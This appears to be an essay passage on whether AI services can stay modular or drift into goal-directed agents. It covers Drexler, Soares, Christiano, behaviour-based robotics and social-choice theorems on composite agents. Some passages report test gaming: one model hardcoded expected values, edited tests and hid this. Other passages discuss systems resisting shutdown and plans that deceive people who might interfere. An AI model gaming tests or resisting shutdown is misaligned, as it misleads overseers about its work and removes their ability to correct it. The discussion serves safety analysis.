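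Language models have since confirmed much of what Ngo wrote about shared abilities. However, they gained most of their breadth by predicting text, without an open-ended goal, whereas Ngo had suggested training agents in simulated worlds as a likely route. His argument about the overseer has held up better, because orchestrators now do much of the work he described, but it still depends on the overseer having a goal beyond the task.

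### Shah's two questions

Shah came to think that his disagreement with Drexler contained two separate questions:

- Will AI systems be modular and transparent, or opaque and closely integrated?
- If they are integrated, will they pursue long-term goals in the way people feared an AGI agent would?

A translation model shows why the answers can differ. It is opaque and integrated, and it stops at the end of the text.

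Shah disagreed with Drexler about integration. He expected an integrated system to outperform a structured one on any particular task, given enough data, computing power and model capacity. His main evidence was end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole system at once to improve its final output, without specifying the steps in between. This method had already outperformed structured approaches in computer vision and language processing. Structured systems do better when resources are scarce, and he thought they would also do better in conditions unlike those in training.

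The harder the task, the more data and computing power are needed before integrated systems outperform structured ones. Shah therefore expected that, at any time, people would use structured systems for the hardest tasks AI can do. Integrated systems would later take over those tasks, while new structured systems attempted harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached human level or a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

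He was much closer to Drexler on long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried that training might produce a model that runs its own search in pursuit of a goal its developers didn't choose.

Modularity is also a matter of degree. One commenter imagined a language service used by a keyboard's auto-correction, a text classifier and a translator. Each of them sends its errors back, and the language service adjusts to suit them all. Shah noted that this would make the information passed between the modules harder for people to read. A system can therefore lose the safety benefits of modularity even if its modules remain separate.

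### What stops someone from wiring services together

Shah asked about long-term goals only in integrated systems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Shah about modular ones. Drexler's plan for a world with dangerous agents relies on a period of "unopposed preparation", in which people use highly capable services to build defences before such agents exist. Dai asked what would create this period, since people could connect the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as the services existed. If a fast builder could take over the world before the defences were ready, many people would have a motive to try.

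Shah first replied that the connected system would lack long-term aims. He considered a plan maker that thinks for an hour and a plan executor that performs the next step of a plan. Both have limits, so both count as services. Together they are generally intelligent, but he thought they would have no convergent instrumental goals, which are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any other goal.

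Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. Limiting the planner to an hour of thinking doesn't prevent the plan from including steps to deceive people who might interfere, or even to kill everyone. A person could read the plan and reject it, but a builder in a hurry might remove this review and have the planner send its plans directly to the executor.

Shah withdrew his first answer and said instead that the dangerous aims would be in the plan, not the service. He said this felt easier to deal with, though he had trouble explaining why. His later reasons were that nobody has trained the whole system towards one goal, that its aims depend on the request, and that people can inspect a plan or check it against a model of human approval. He also agreed that Drexler hadn't argued this point strongly enough to convince everyone.

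Dai was largely right that connecting a planner to an executor would be easy. It now takes a set of instructions, some tools and a loop, and Drexler has accepted that general agents may be easier to build than he thought. A long period of preparation between capable services and capable agents is therefore unlikely. Shah's distinction still matters, because a system that takes its goal from a request can be given a different one later, while a system trained towards a goal of its own might resist the change. A planner connected to an executor is the first kind of system, and it is dangerous mainly when someone gives it a bad goal or carelessly accepts a bad plan.

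### Long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't think a capable system can be indifferent to its goal. In 2023, he responded to people who said that language models had turned out to have few desires, contrary to earlier warnings. He said the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

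He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, without claiming that the system has feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense, but people would have reason to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

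Long tasks require this sort of behaviour because nobody can write the whole plan in advance. If each of *n* steps can turn out in *b* ways, a plan that covers every case has *bⁿ* branches. Ten steps with ten possible results each give 10 billion. The practical alternative is to keep the planner running so that it can take in what happened and find another way to the target. Soares infers that a system able to finish hard projects will be good at removing obstacles in general, and that people who try to switch it off may be among them.

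He also claims, with less argument, that the target may differ from the one in training. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they developed a taste for good meals and admiring friends. The difference became obvious once they invented birth control.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that Soares had treated two meanings of "want" as one. A user can ask a system at every step which action would best achieve *X*, and it will adapt to obstacles, but the user can then ask about *Y* instead. Such a system wants things in Soares's sense, but its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI taking over need a goal that people can't control or detect. Christiano thought a different link was more likely, in which a system that earns high reward in many settings may come to pursue reward, or something that usually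 goes with it, however long its tasks are.

Another participant described a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. The AI could learn to take steps that the rater approves of without caring how the project ends. It is uncertain whether such a system would be competitive. A defender of Soares answered that an AI with a controllable want still wants something, and that whether people can see and control the want is a separate question.

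AI systems have since become far better at long tasks. By late 2026 they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work around obstacles. This supports the link between long tasks and persistence, but that link was already nearly true by definition. The claim about the target matters more for safety and needs separate evidence.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks. It returned the values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, or it changed the tests. Some users reported that it hid the cheating in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this behavior. According to the supplement, it arose because training rewards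 any cheating that goes undetected, and because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more "driven". The supplement adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers and investors want them.

The cheating shows a system pursuing something other than what its user asked for, but it fits Christiano's account at least as well as Soares's, since passing tests earned reward in training. It also began and ended within single tasks, so it isn't evidence of a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

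### Drexler on where wanting comes from

Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (*AI Prospects*, November 2025) argues that people expect AI to have goals of its own because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms by whether they survive and reproduce, so every animal's abilities developed to serve those ends. AI development selects parameters, network designs and training methods by how well they perform tasks, not by whether an individual system survives.

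According to Drexler, this produces "responsive agency" by default, in which systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Continuity doesn't require any machine to preserve itself, because a fleet of machines can share what each one learns. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often at the expense of their ability to survive in the wild. He therefore worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways than about systems that fight to survive.

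The essay is more cautious than its title. Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways. This behavior may come from human writing, reinforcement learning, designs that maintain a goal over time, or economic pressure. He calls these cases "contingent agency" and thinks developers can address them, because they come from particular conditions, not from intelligence itself. In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he explicitly says that arguments about instrumental goals are correct when their conditions hold. He also claims that "foundational survival drives" don't emerge by default from current methods, and that people can structure highly capable AI so that it stays steerable.

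The contrast with evolution is a good answer to Ngo's premise that AI will probably resemble people because people are the only known example of general intelligence. It is a much weaker answer to Soares, who derives wanting from the demands of long tasks and uses evolution only as an illustration. A system that is switched off halfway through a month-long project doesn't finish it, so developers who select systems for finishing such projects also select for persistence. The drive to continue would then be a by-product of selecting for task performance, which is what Drexler says developers do. Drexler could classify this drive as contingent agency, but that label would mean little if the drive arises in most valuable work.

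In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on Drexler and adds that an AI system will sit idle forever if nobody prompts it. That is true of a language model by itself, but a few lines of ordinary software can prompt it every minute for what to do next.

*The Resource Frame* also claims that the burden of proof is uneven, because Drexler's opponents must show that dangerous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while Drexler need only show that some designs stay steerable. This works against someone who says that safe, capable systems are impossible, but Dai never said that. His argument requires only that one builder connect the services into an agent before anyone can defend against it.

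### What works best and what people build

Gwern's argument about intelligence, Ngo's about tasks that don't divide into parts, and Shah's about end-to-end training are all claims about what works best. So is Soares's argument that no system can do long tasks well without something like wanting. Armstrong's argument is about which plan would work best, although a person must still adopt it. Better modular systems would weaken most of these arguments, and a steerable system that matched the best agents on long projects would directly counter Soares's.

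Dai's question and the supplement's point about AI companies both concern what people will choose to build, and neither depends on agents being better. As one reader of Drexler pointed out, even if services could do all the productive work in an economy, a person who simply wants more money has a use for an agent that earns it without supervision. Gwern argues on economic grounds that people will choose agents because they work better than tools. Better performance doesn't guarantee that choice, and Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop adoption even if agents do work better.

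## The view that direction can come from the modules themselves

Drexler wants people to hold the overall goal, and his critics expect an agent to end up holding it. Other AI researchers, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, argued that no part of a system has to hold it. They thought a machine could act sensibly if its modules responded to the world and to each other in the right way. Several of them built or simulated such machines, so there is evidence about how well the idea works.

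### Minsky's society of simple agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small, mindless parts, with no central self telling them what to do. He called the parts agents and groups of them agencies. His agents are modules in the sense used here. For example, an agency for building a tower of blocks might contain agents for finding a block, grasping it and moving it.

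In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who later tried to repair this tradition from within, describes how the agencies compete. In a child, an agency for play competes with an agency for food. If play wins, the agencies for playing with blocks and playing with dolls compete next. If blocks win, the child plays with blocks as a result of two separate contests, and no part of the mind has compared playing with blocks to eating. Another network of agents handles memory, and the two networks can activate each other.

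Minsky did include one part with a wider view, a "B brain" that watches the main "A brain" for faults such as redundant work or feedback loops. According to Bryson, nobody ever fully implemented the model. The model describes how a mind without a director might be organised, but it provides no evidence that such a mind would work.

### Brooks's layers

Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots using his own design, the subsumption architecture. His stated goal was to make mobile robots that could operate by themselves for long periods. Most robots of the time worked in a sequence, with one component interpreting sensor data, another planning and another moving the motors. Brooks instead gave each task its own complete path from sensors to motors, and stacked the tasks in layers.

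One of his diagrams, which Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, reproduces, shows eight layers for a mobile robot. The lowest three are avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. In an office they could work like this:

- The bottom layer steers away from anything close by. With only this layer, the robot stands still until someone approaches, then backs away.
- The second layer sends the wheels a new random heading every so often. The bottom layer still works, so the robot drifts around the office without hitting the desks.
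- The third layer looks for open space. When it detects a corridor, it replaces the random heading with one that leads down the corridor.

A higher layer can "subsume" a lower module, meaning it blocks the module's output or replaces it with a signal of its own. It can also feed a signal into the lower module or reset it. When the exploring layer detects no open space, it sends nothing and the random headings pass through again. Designers can therefore add a layer without rebuilding the ones beneath it, and the robot still wanders if the exploring layer breaks.

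Someone watching this robot might say it is searching the building, although no component represents a search or a building. Brooks at first held that memory, judgment, attention and reasoning were descriptions people give of a robot's behaviour, and did not belong in the machinery that controls it.

Tyrrell objects that the architecture is a way of building robots and includes no method for choosing between actions. It leaves open how to weigh one stimulus against another, or which task should take priority when two compete. The designer decides these questions separately for each connection between modules.

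### Maes's network of modules

Pattie Maes, also at MIT, thought that purely reactive systems were hard to design, could not anticipate the results of their actions and had no notion of goals. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) proposed a network that had goals and could look ahead, but still had no component that made plans. She set out the network's rules again in *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991).

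Each module in the network has a list of conditions that must hold before it can act, an "add list" of facts that its action should make true, and a "delete list" of facts that its action should make false. For example, a robot's module for picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand. Its action adds "board in hand" and deletes both of those conditions. Each module also has an activation level, a number that rises and falls. The robot has a list of goals, each with a strength. In Maes's example, the robot's goal of sanding the board has strength 40, and its goal of spray-painting itself has strength 90.

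Activation enters the network from outside in two ways, and a third outside influence removes it:

- The current situation activates modules whose conditions match what the sensors report.
- Goals activate modules that would achieve them, in proportion to each goal's strength.
- Goals already achieved, which Maes calls protected goals, inhibit modules that would undo them.

The modules also activate and inhibit each other. A module that is ready to act passes activation forward to modules that could act after it, while one that isn't ready passes activation back to modules that could supply its missing conditions. Every module inhibits those that would undo a condition it needs.

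The network repeats these steps in rounds, scaling the levels so that their average stays constant. A module acts when its conditions hold, its level passes a threshold and no other ready module has a higher level. Its level then returns to zero. If no module qualifies, the threshold falls by 10% and the network runs another round. A high threshold gives activation more time to spread, so the choice of module depends on steps further ahead, but the robot reacts more slowly.

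### A worked example with three modules

A small version of the board-sanding robot shows how this produces a sequence. It has three modules:

| Module | Conditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | board within reach, hand empty | board in hand | board within reach, hand empty |
| Sand | board in hand | board sanded | nothing |
| Put down | board in hand | board within reach, hand empty | board in hand |

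The goals are "board sanded", with strength 40, and "hand empty", with strength 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, each module keeps half its level from the previous round, receives 10 if its conditions hold, and passes on or takes away half its previous level along each link. Levels can't go below zero. A module can act when its level reaches the threshold, which starts at 20.

| Round | Threshold | Pick up | Sand | Put down | Result |
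|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | No action |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 60 | 0 | The robot picks up the board |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | The robot sands it |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | The robot puts it down |

In round 1, the sanding module gets 40 from its goal but can't act without a board in the hand. The pick-up module gets 10 because its conditions hold and loses 10 because it would undo "hand empty". In round 2, the sanding module passes half of its 40 back to the pick-up module, which is enough for the robot to pick up the board.

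The robot can then also put the board down, which would empty its hand again. The put-down module gets 20 in round 3, but the sanding module takes away 30, half its previous level, because sanding still requires the board. Once the robot has sanded the board, the sanding module's level drops to zero and it stops inhibiting the put-down module, so the robot puts the board down in round 4.

Someone had to supply the conditions, lists and numbers that produce the sequence "pick up, sand, put down", which no module contains. If the designer raises the strength of "hand empty" from 10 to 60, the robot never picks up the board, because the pick-up module then loses 60 and gets back at most 40 from the sanding module.

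The small network also doesn't stop unless its designer adds a rule for stopping. If it keeps running after round 4, the threshold falls while the modules continue to activate each other, and in round 11 the robot picks up the sanded board again.

### Tuning the network

Maes's full network has five global settings, which control the threshold, the influence of goals, the influence of the situation, the sensitivity to conflicts and how much past activation carries over. If the sensitivity to conflicts is higher than the influence of goals, the network gives more weight to avoiding conflicts than to achieving goals. At first, Maes chose the settings by trial and error, which was sometimes very difficult because changing one setting altered the effects of the others.

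She also found that networks could get stuck in a deadlock, with no module able to reach the threshold, or in a loop that made no progress. A single module cannot detect either problem, because that requires information about the whole network. Her solution, which resembles Minsky's B brain, was to add a second network of nine modules that monitor the first and change its settings. For example, one module lowers the threshold during a deadlock, and another raises it when the first network acts too hastily.

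In Maes's tests, the second network started from random settings and fairly quickly found ones that triggered no further corrections. This shows that one distributed system can supervise another. It is weaker evidence that the robots behaved well, because the second network's standards determined which choices counted as wrong. Maes still set that network's parameters by hand.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

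Toby Tyrrell tested Maes's network on a harder problem for his doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. He simulated an animal that had to find food and water, keep warm, stay clean, watch for predators, return to its den at night and find mates. Its senses were unreliable and its needs often conflicted. Tyrrell scored each method of choosing actions by how many times the animal mated before it died, averaged over about 6,600 simulated lives in four versions of the environment.

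| Method | How it chooses an action | Average matings |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Every need rates the possible actions, and the action with the best combined rating wins | 8.31 |
| Drives | The most urgent need wins, then fixed rules choose an action for it | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | One option wins at each level, from general needs down to actions | 6.11 |
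| Lorenz | Urges build up like water in a tank until the animal acts on them | 2.71 |
| Maes | Activation spreads between modules until one can act | 0.25 |

Tyrrell tried four versions of Maes's network and many settings, and traced its failure to the way goals affect it. A goal directly activates only the module that would satisfy it, such as drinking, and that module then activates preparatory ones, such as approaching water. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, and is standing on food with water in sight, should eat, because the meal is immediate and certain. But the network tended to select approaching the water. Drinking wasn't yet possible, so the drinking module passed activation back to the approach module, which passed activation forward again. This loop kept raising the activation of both modules, while the eating module was not part of a similar loop. The same kind of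 feedback makes the small robot pick up its finished board again.

A second flaw concerns how to combine activation from several modules. Exploring can help the animal find food, water and a mate, so the exploring module should get activation for all three needs. The module for approaching food gets activation from three eating modules, one for each type of food, but all three serve the same hunger. Adding up the inputs counts hunger three times, while averaging them gives exploring too little activation. Tyrrell found no rule that handled both cases.

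These design flaws are stronger evidence than the scores, as Tyrrell says. He spent about the same time tuning each method, but he didn't change them equally. The winner was his own extension of a design by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton. His first version scored zero because the animal kept moving and never stopped to eat or mate. He fixed this by penalising distant or uncertain rewards and changing how the method combined preferences. He decided fixing Maes's network would require changing its basic concepts, so he stopped. He also acknowledged Maes's report that it worked well on planning problems, which are more like sanding a board than surviving in the wild.

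The results count against Maes's mechanism, but they don't show that an animal needs a director, because the winning design doesn't have one either. That design is a hierarchy in which all the needs stay active and the only choice is between actions. An animal near a hazard can therefore move in a direction that avoids the hazard and also leads to food. The drives method and the hierarchical decision structure pick one need before choosing an action, so they miss such compromises, and both scored lower.

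### Bryson's ordered plans

According to Bryson, behaviour-based methods greatly improved robots and virtual characters, but the agents then stopped growing more complex while still well short of animal intelligence. One reason she gives is that some knowledge, such as the details of an agent's own body and surroundings, is easier for the agent to learn than for a designer to program. The other is that programming the arbitration between modules took exponentially more work as designers added modules and made them more complex. With *n* modules, any of as many as 2*ⁿ* combinations could be ready at the same time, which is about 1,000 for ten modules and a million for twenty. By the late 1990s, she writes, robots that combined behaviour modules with central planning had far outstripped the purely behaviour-based ones.

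Bryson thinks a module can reasonably detect when it *can* act, but knowing when it *should* act takes information the module shouldn't need. One of her examples is a robot that patrols a building and passes through the same junction several times on each round. The junction looks the same each time, but the correct turn depends on where the robot has been and where it needs to go next, so a module that responds only to what the sensors detect can't choose it.

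Her remedy was to keep the modules and put all the arbitration in one place. In behaviour-oriented design, which Bryson (2001), in *Intelligence by Design*, sets out, each module handles its own sensing, memory and actions, and one special module decides which of them may act. It does this with plans that the designer writes by hand. The basic form is a list in order of priority, and the first line whose condition holds determines the action. For the board-sanding robot, the list could be:

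1. If the board is sanded and the hand is empty, stop.
2. If the board is sanded and in the hand, put it down.
3. If the board is in the hand, sand it.
4. If the board is within reach and the hand is empty, pick it up.

The robot performs the same three actions as before, then stops. The designer has no strengths or thresholds to tune. If someone takes the board away halfway through, the robot starts again from whichever line applies. But the designer now has to work out the order of the list, which Maes's network derived from the modules' conditions, and find the right place in it for each new skill.

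In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested this approach in Tyrrell's simulated environment, where it outperformed his best method. Her animal ignored much of its surroundings while it pursued a more important need, so it lost some of the compromises that Tyrrell valued. Its control system was simpler to design, however. In both comparisons the experimenter's own design won, so some of the advantage may come from the designer's skill with a familiar method. Bryson's result still shows that an animal can do well in this environment without weighing every need at every moment.

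Bryson's special module is central, but it isn't an integrating agent, because it applies an arbitration rule and can't choose a different goal or invent a new plan. The tradition's critics were right that arbitration becomes hard to manage when designers spread it across many modules, but Bryson solved that problem with a module much simpler than an agent that holds the overall goal.

### When modules should belong to one agent

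Bryson, in *Where Should Complexity Go?*, extends the argument to systems of several agents. She argues that modules that must coordinate extensively in real time should usually be parts of one agent, where they can share information directly and a central plan can resolve conflicts. Separate agents make sense when communication is slow or resource-intensive and they need little of it.

She draws partly on animals, which behave in complicated ways but communicate with simple signals. A deer that tried to direct another deer's steps would need to know how far the other could jump and how tired it was, and keep sending new instructions. It is much easier to signal danger and let each deer choose its own path.

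In the hospital example, the forecasting module could send the scheduling module one forecast a week, so the two could easily be separate agents. A robot's arm and wheels need to adjust to each other many times a second, so they belong in a single agent. How often the parts need to coordinate also matters for flat teams of language-model agents, which have to coordinate through messages.

Bryson accepts that negotiation or voting could work inside a single agent if the decision isn't urgent and many of the modules are alike. She thinks this is rare, because small differences between modules usually matter. For example, the modules that control a six-legged robot's legs work identically but have to move at different times. Agents generally lack internal negotiation, though Maes's network is a partial exception because its modules compete somewhat like bidders at an auction. Bryson writes that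 the network still takes significant engineering, and that people generally consider it impractical for large systems because it has trouble keeping behaviour coherent.

### Where the goals come from

None of these machines chooses its own goals. According to *Maes Nets*, a set of university lecture notes, the user sets the goals in a Maes network and the environment sets the facts. Tyrrell decided which needs his animal would have, how strongly each would affect it and what would count as success. Bryson writes the priorities into a plan. The designer also divides the work into modules and has to provide some way for the work to end. Maes's network takes over only one of the four jobs from the hospital example, deciding between modules, and its decisions depend on the designer's numbers.

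Animals have goals that no designer gave them, but they are not a clear counterexample because, as Bryson points out, most of the fit between their behaviour and their surroundings came from billions of years of evolution. Designers have to create this fit for artificial agents. Learning can provide some of it, as in agents that train a separate module for each need, but someone still has to specify the needs or the rewards.

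However, removing the component that directs the modules can make a system's goals harder to find. Maes's network has an explicit list of goals, so a person can read the list and change the strength of any goal. Brooks's robot has no list, because its purpose is spread across the connections between its layers. A designer who wanted the robot to guard a door instead of exploring would have to add a layer or rewire the existing ones.

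## Whether a group of goal-directed modules counts as one agent

Someone watching Brooks's robot could describe it as having one purpose, although none of its parts contained that purpose. It is harder to say whether a system has one purpose when its modules have goals of their own. In the hospital, the scheduling module might aim to fill every theatre slot while the forecasting module aims to keep beds free for emergencies. If any such group must behave as one agent with one overall goal, dividing a system into modules offers little protection. Drexler denied that such a group must behave this way, and much of the argument since has been mathematical.

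### Utility functions and rational choice

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When results are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the expected utility. Suppose the scheduling module gives a full clinic a utility of 10, a half-full clinic 6 and an empty one 0. A plan that is certain to half-fill the clinic has an expected utility of 6. A plan with a 70% chance of filling it and a 30% chance of leaving it empty has an expected utility of 7, so the module chooses the second plan.

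In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
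- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, and it can value any outcomes. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of them or adding five to each doesn't change its choices.

### Drexler's case against the single agent

According to Drexler, people in informal discussions of AI safety had widely assumed that a system of rational agents can, or even must, be treated as a single agent. In chapter 6 of his 2019 report, he calls the case for this idea "extraordinarily weak". He is willing to treat each service as a rational agent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because this assumes very little about the service. A system meets their conditions if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, since it then has no second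 choice to contradict the first. The translation program he uses as an example can't violate the conditions, however much it knows, because it is a fixed function.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers danger from the fact that a system maximises a utility function, because the danger depends on which function it is. But it also complicates Drexler's next claim, that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. If the function can cover whole histories of behaviour, every system maximises one that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. Drexler's claim is true and interesting only for utility functions over something narrower, such as the plans a hospital might adopt.

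He supports it partly with game theory, in which rational agents can reach a result that is worse for all of them than another available one. Suppose two wards each have a module that can share spare beds or hold them back. Holding back lets a ward take one more patient but makes the other ward take three fewer. Each module does better for its own ward by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore hold back, and each ward takes two fewer patients than it would if both shared, which a single agent in charge of both wards would have done.

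Drexler also points out that clients often want services to compete with each other. He considers it a fundamental difference from dealing with a single agent that a client can consult one service without the other. This last argument is weaker, because anyone can telephone two departments of a company separately, and the company may still act as one agent. Consulting two services separately helps the client only if their answers are independent.

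He accepts that a group of services can become one agent, by design or by accident, and concludes only that it doesn't have to.

### A vote that goes in circles

The standard example of rational parts forming an irrational whole goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three modules each rank three plans for the hospital, and the system chooses between any two plans by majority vote.

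| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | A | B | C |
| Forecasting | B | C | A |
| Messaging | C | A | B |

The scheduling, messaging and forecasting modules each rank plans A, B and C consistently, but their majority preferences form a cycle. Scheduling and messaging rank A above B, scheduling and forecasting rank B above C, and forecasting and messaging rank C above A. No utility function over the plans can describe these majority preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

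If each change of plan costs a small fee, the system can lose money indefinitely. It pays to switch from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. A majority supported every switch, but the system has paid three fees to return to its original plan.

With three modules and three plans, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If the rankings were random, a cycle would occur about once in 18 cases. Real modules don't rank plans at random, so the actual rate could be much higher or lower.

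When most modules prefer plan A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, an orchestrator can stop the cycle by running only two votes, the first between two plans and the second between the winner and the remaining plan. The order of the votes then decides the result. If the first vote is between A and B, C wins overall. If it is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between C and A, B wins. An orchestrator with no vote of its own can therefore get any of the three plans by choosing the order, so whatever sets the order determines the system's direction.

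### Judgements that don't fit together

Majorities can also contradict themselves about facts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose the hospital should open a Saturday clinic if, and only if, enough patients want one and enough staff can work in it. The three modules vote on each point:

| | Enough patients? | Enough staff? | Open the clinic? |
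|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduling | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of modules can accept two conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when every module reasons correctly. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, majority voting included, can guarantee consistent answers if it counts all members equally, treats every question the same way and accepts any consistent set of individual views.

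The designer has to give something up. One option is to let the modules vote only on the two conditions and let software draw the conclusion. The hospital then opens a clinic that two of its three modules oppose. List and Pettit see such cases as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right, with judgements that differ from those of most members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises List and Pettit's definition, under which a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members don't have to share any beliefs or desires.

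*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies this theory to advanced AI. It suggests that because specialists have to coordinate, AI agents could form group agents such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through markets in AI services. That is plausible, but the dilemma shows that a group needs a suitable procedure to reach a consistent view, and that majority voting isn't enough even when each specialist is consistent.

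### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 can seem to support the opposite conclusion. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises, which for modules would be these:

- The preferences of the whole system meet the conditions for expected utility.
- So do the preferences of every module.
- If every module finds one option at least as good as another, so does the whole, and if at least one module also strictly prefers it, so does the whole.

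The utility of the whole is therefore a weighted sum of the modules' utilities. For three modules, *U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃, where each *w* is a positive weight.

The whole must be indifferent between two options whenever all its modules are, so its utility depends only on theirs. Expected utilities are averages, so each module's utility for an even gamble between two outcomes is the average of its utilities for those outcomes, and the same must be true of the whole. Uneven gambles work the same way, with the averages weighted by probability. The function that maps the modules' utilities to the whole's therefore preserves averages, which means it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

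Suppose the modules in the voting example have these utilities:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Forecasting | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Messaging | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The sum ranks B first, then A, then C, with no cycle. Doubling the messaging module's weight changes the totals to 20, 16 and 22, and C wins. Since utilities have no natural unit, the modules' preferences alone can't determine the weights, and someone has to choose them. Drexler makes this point when he writes that there is no "canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents".

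Harsanyi's theorem assumes, rather than shows, that a group of rational modules is rational as a whole. It proves what form such a group must take if it respects unanimous preferences. The majority-voting system meets the other premises, because its three modules have good utilities and, whenever all three prefer one plan to another, it adopts that plan. But its choices cycle, so it isn't rational as a whole and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

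Harsanyi wanted to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), the economist Amartya Sen later criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. Much of that dispute is about whether the utilities in the theorems measure well-being, which doesn't affect whether a group of modules counts as one agent. Two other objections are relevant to that question.

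A group can have good reasons to be incoherent, in the sense of violating expected utility theory. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether an overall ranking should obey the theory, and cites the economist Peter Diamond. In a hospital version of his objection, two equally ill patients need the last operating theatre slot, and tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so a system that maximises expected utility over who gets the slot can't prefer the toss to both alternatives, but a hospital that does prefer it isn't making a mistake.

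The other objection is that modules may have different beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem requires probabilities that are objective or that everyone agrees on, as *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* explains, and modules with different forecasts violate this assumption. Suppose a plan gives the scheduling module 10 units of utility in a mild winter and takes away 20 in a severe one, and the emergency module's payoffs are reversed. If each module is 90% sure of the winter that suits it, each expects to gain 7 units, so both support the plan. But their total utility falls by 10 in either kind of winter. A combined agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of their utilities would therefore reject a plan that both modules support.

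### Modules with vetoes

Majority voting among modules can produce cycles, and giving each module a veto avoids them. If every module had to agree before the hospital changed its plan, each of the three swaps would fail because one module would object. The hospital would keep its original plan and pay no fees.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth turned this into a general argument in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined a committee of two choosing a pizza, in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom. Whichever pizza the committee already has, it won't trade it for the other. The committee has no preference between the two pizzas, so its preferences are incomplete. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap freely. Nobody can take the committee's money by leading it through a cycle of trades, but it doesn't maximise a utility function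 over pizzas.

Wentworth showed that unanimous committees can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. His main real-world example was a financial market, which is very hard to exploit because each trader refuses trades that would make them worse off. But what the market does next depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which can differ even when prices are the same. He suggested that committees could replace single agents in many models, including models of people. He left uncertainty out of the argument and called extending the argument to include it a wide-open problem.

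If he was right, a composite system could be competent, avoid obvious waste and still have no single goal. Four years later he decided he had been wrong.

### Why vetoes may not last

Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that a committee like this misses gains it could have. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use their own invented tastes in pizza as the example:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
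|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
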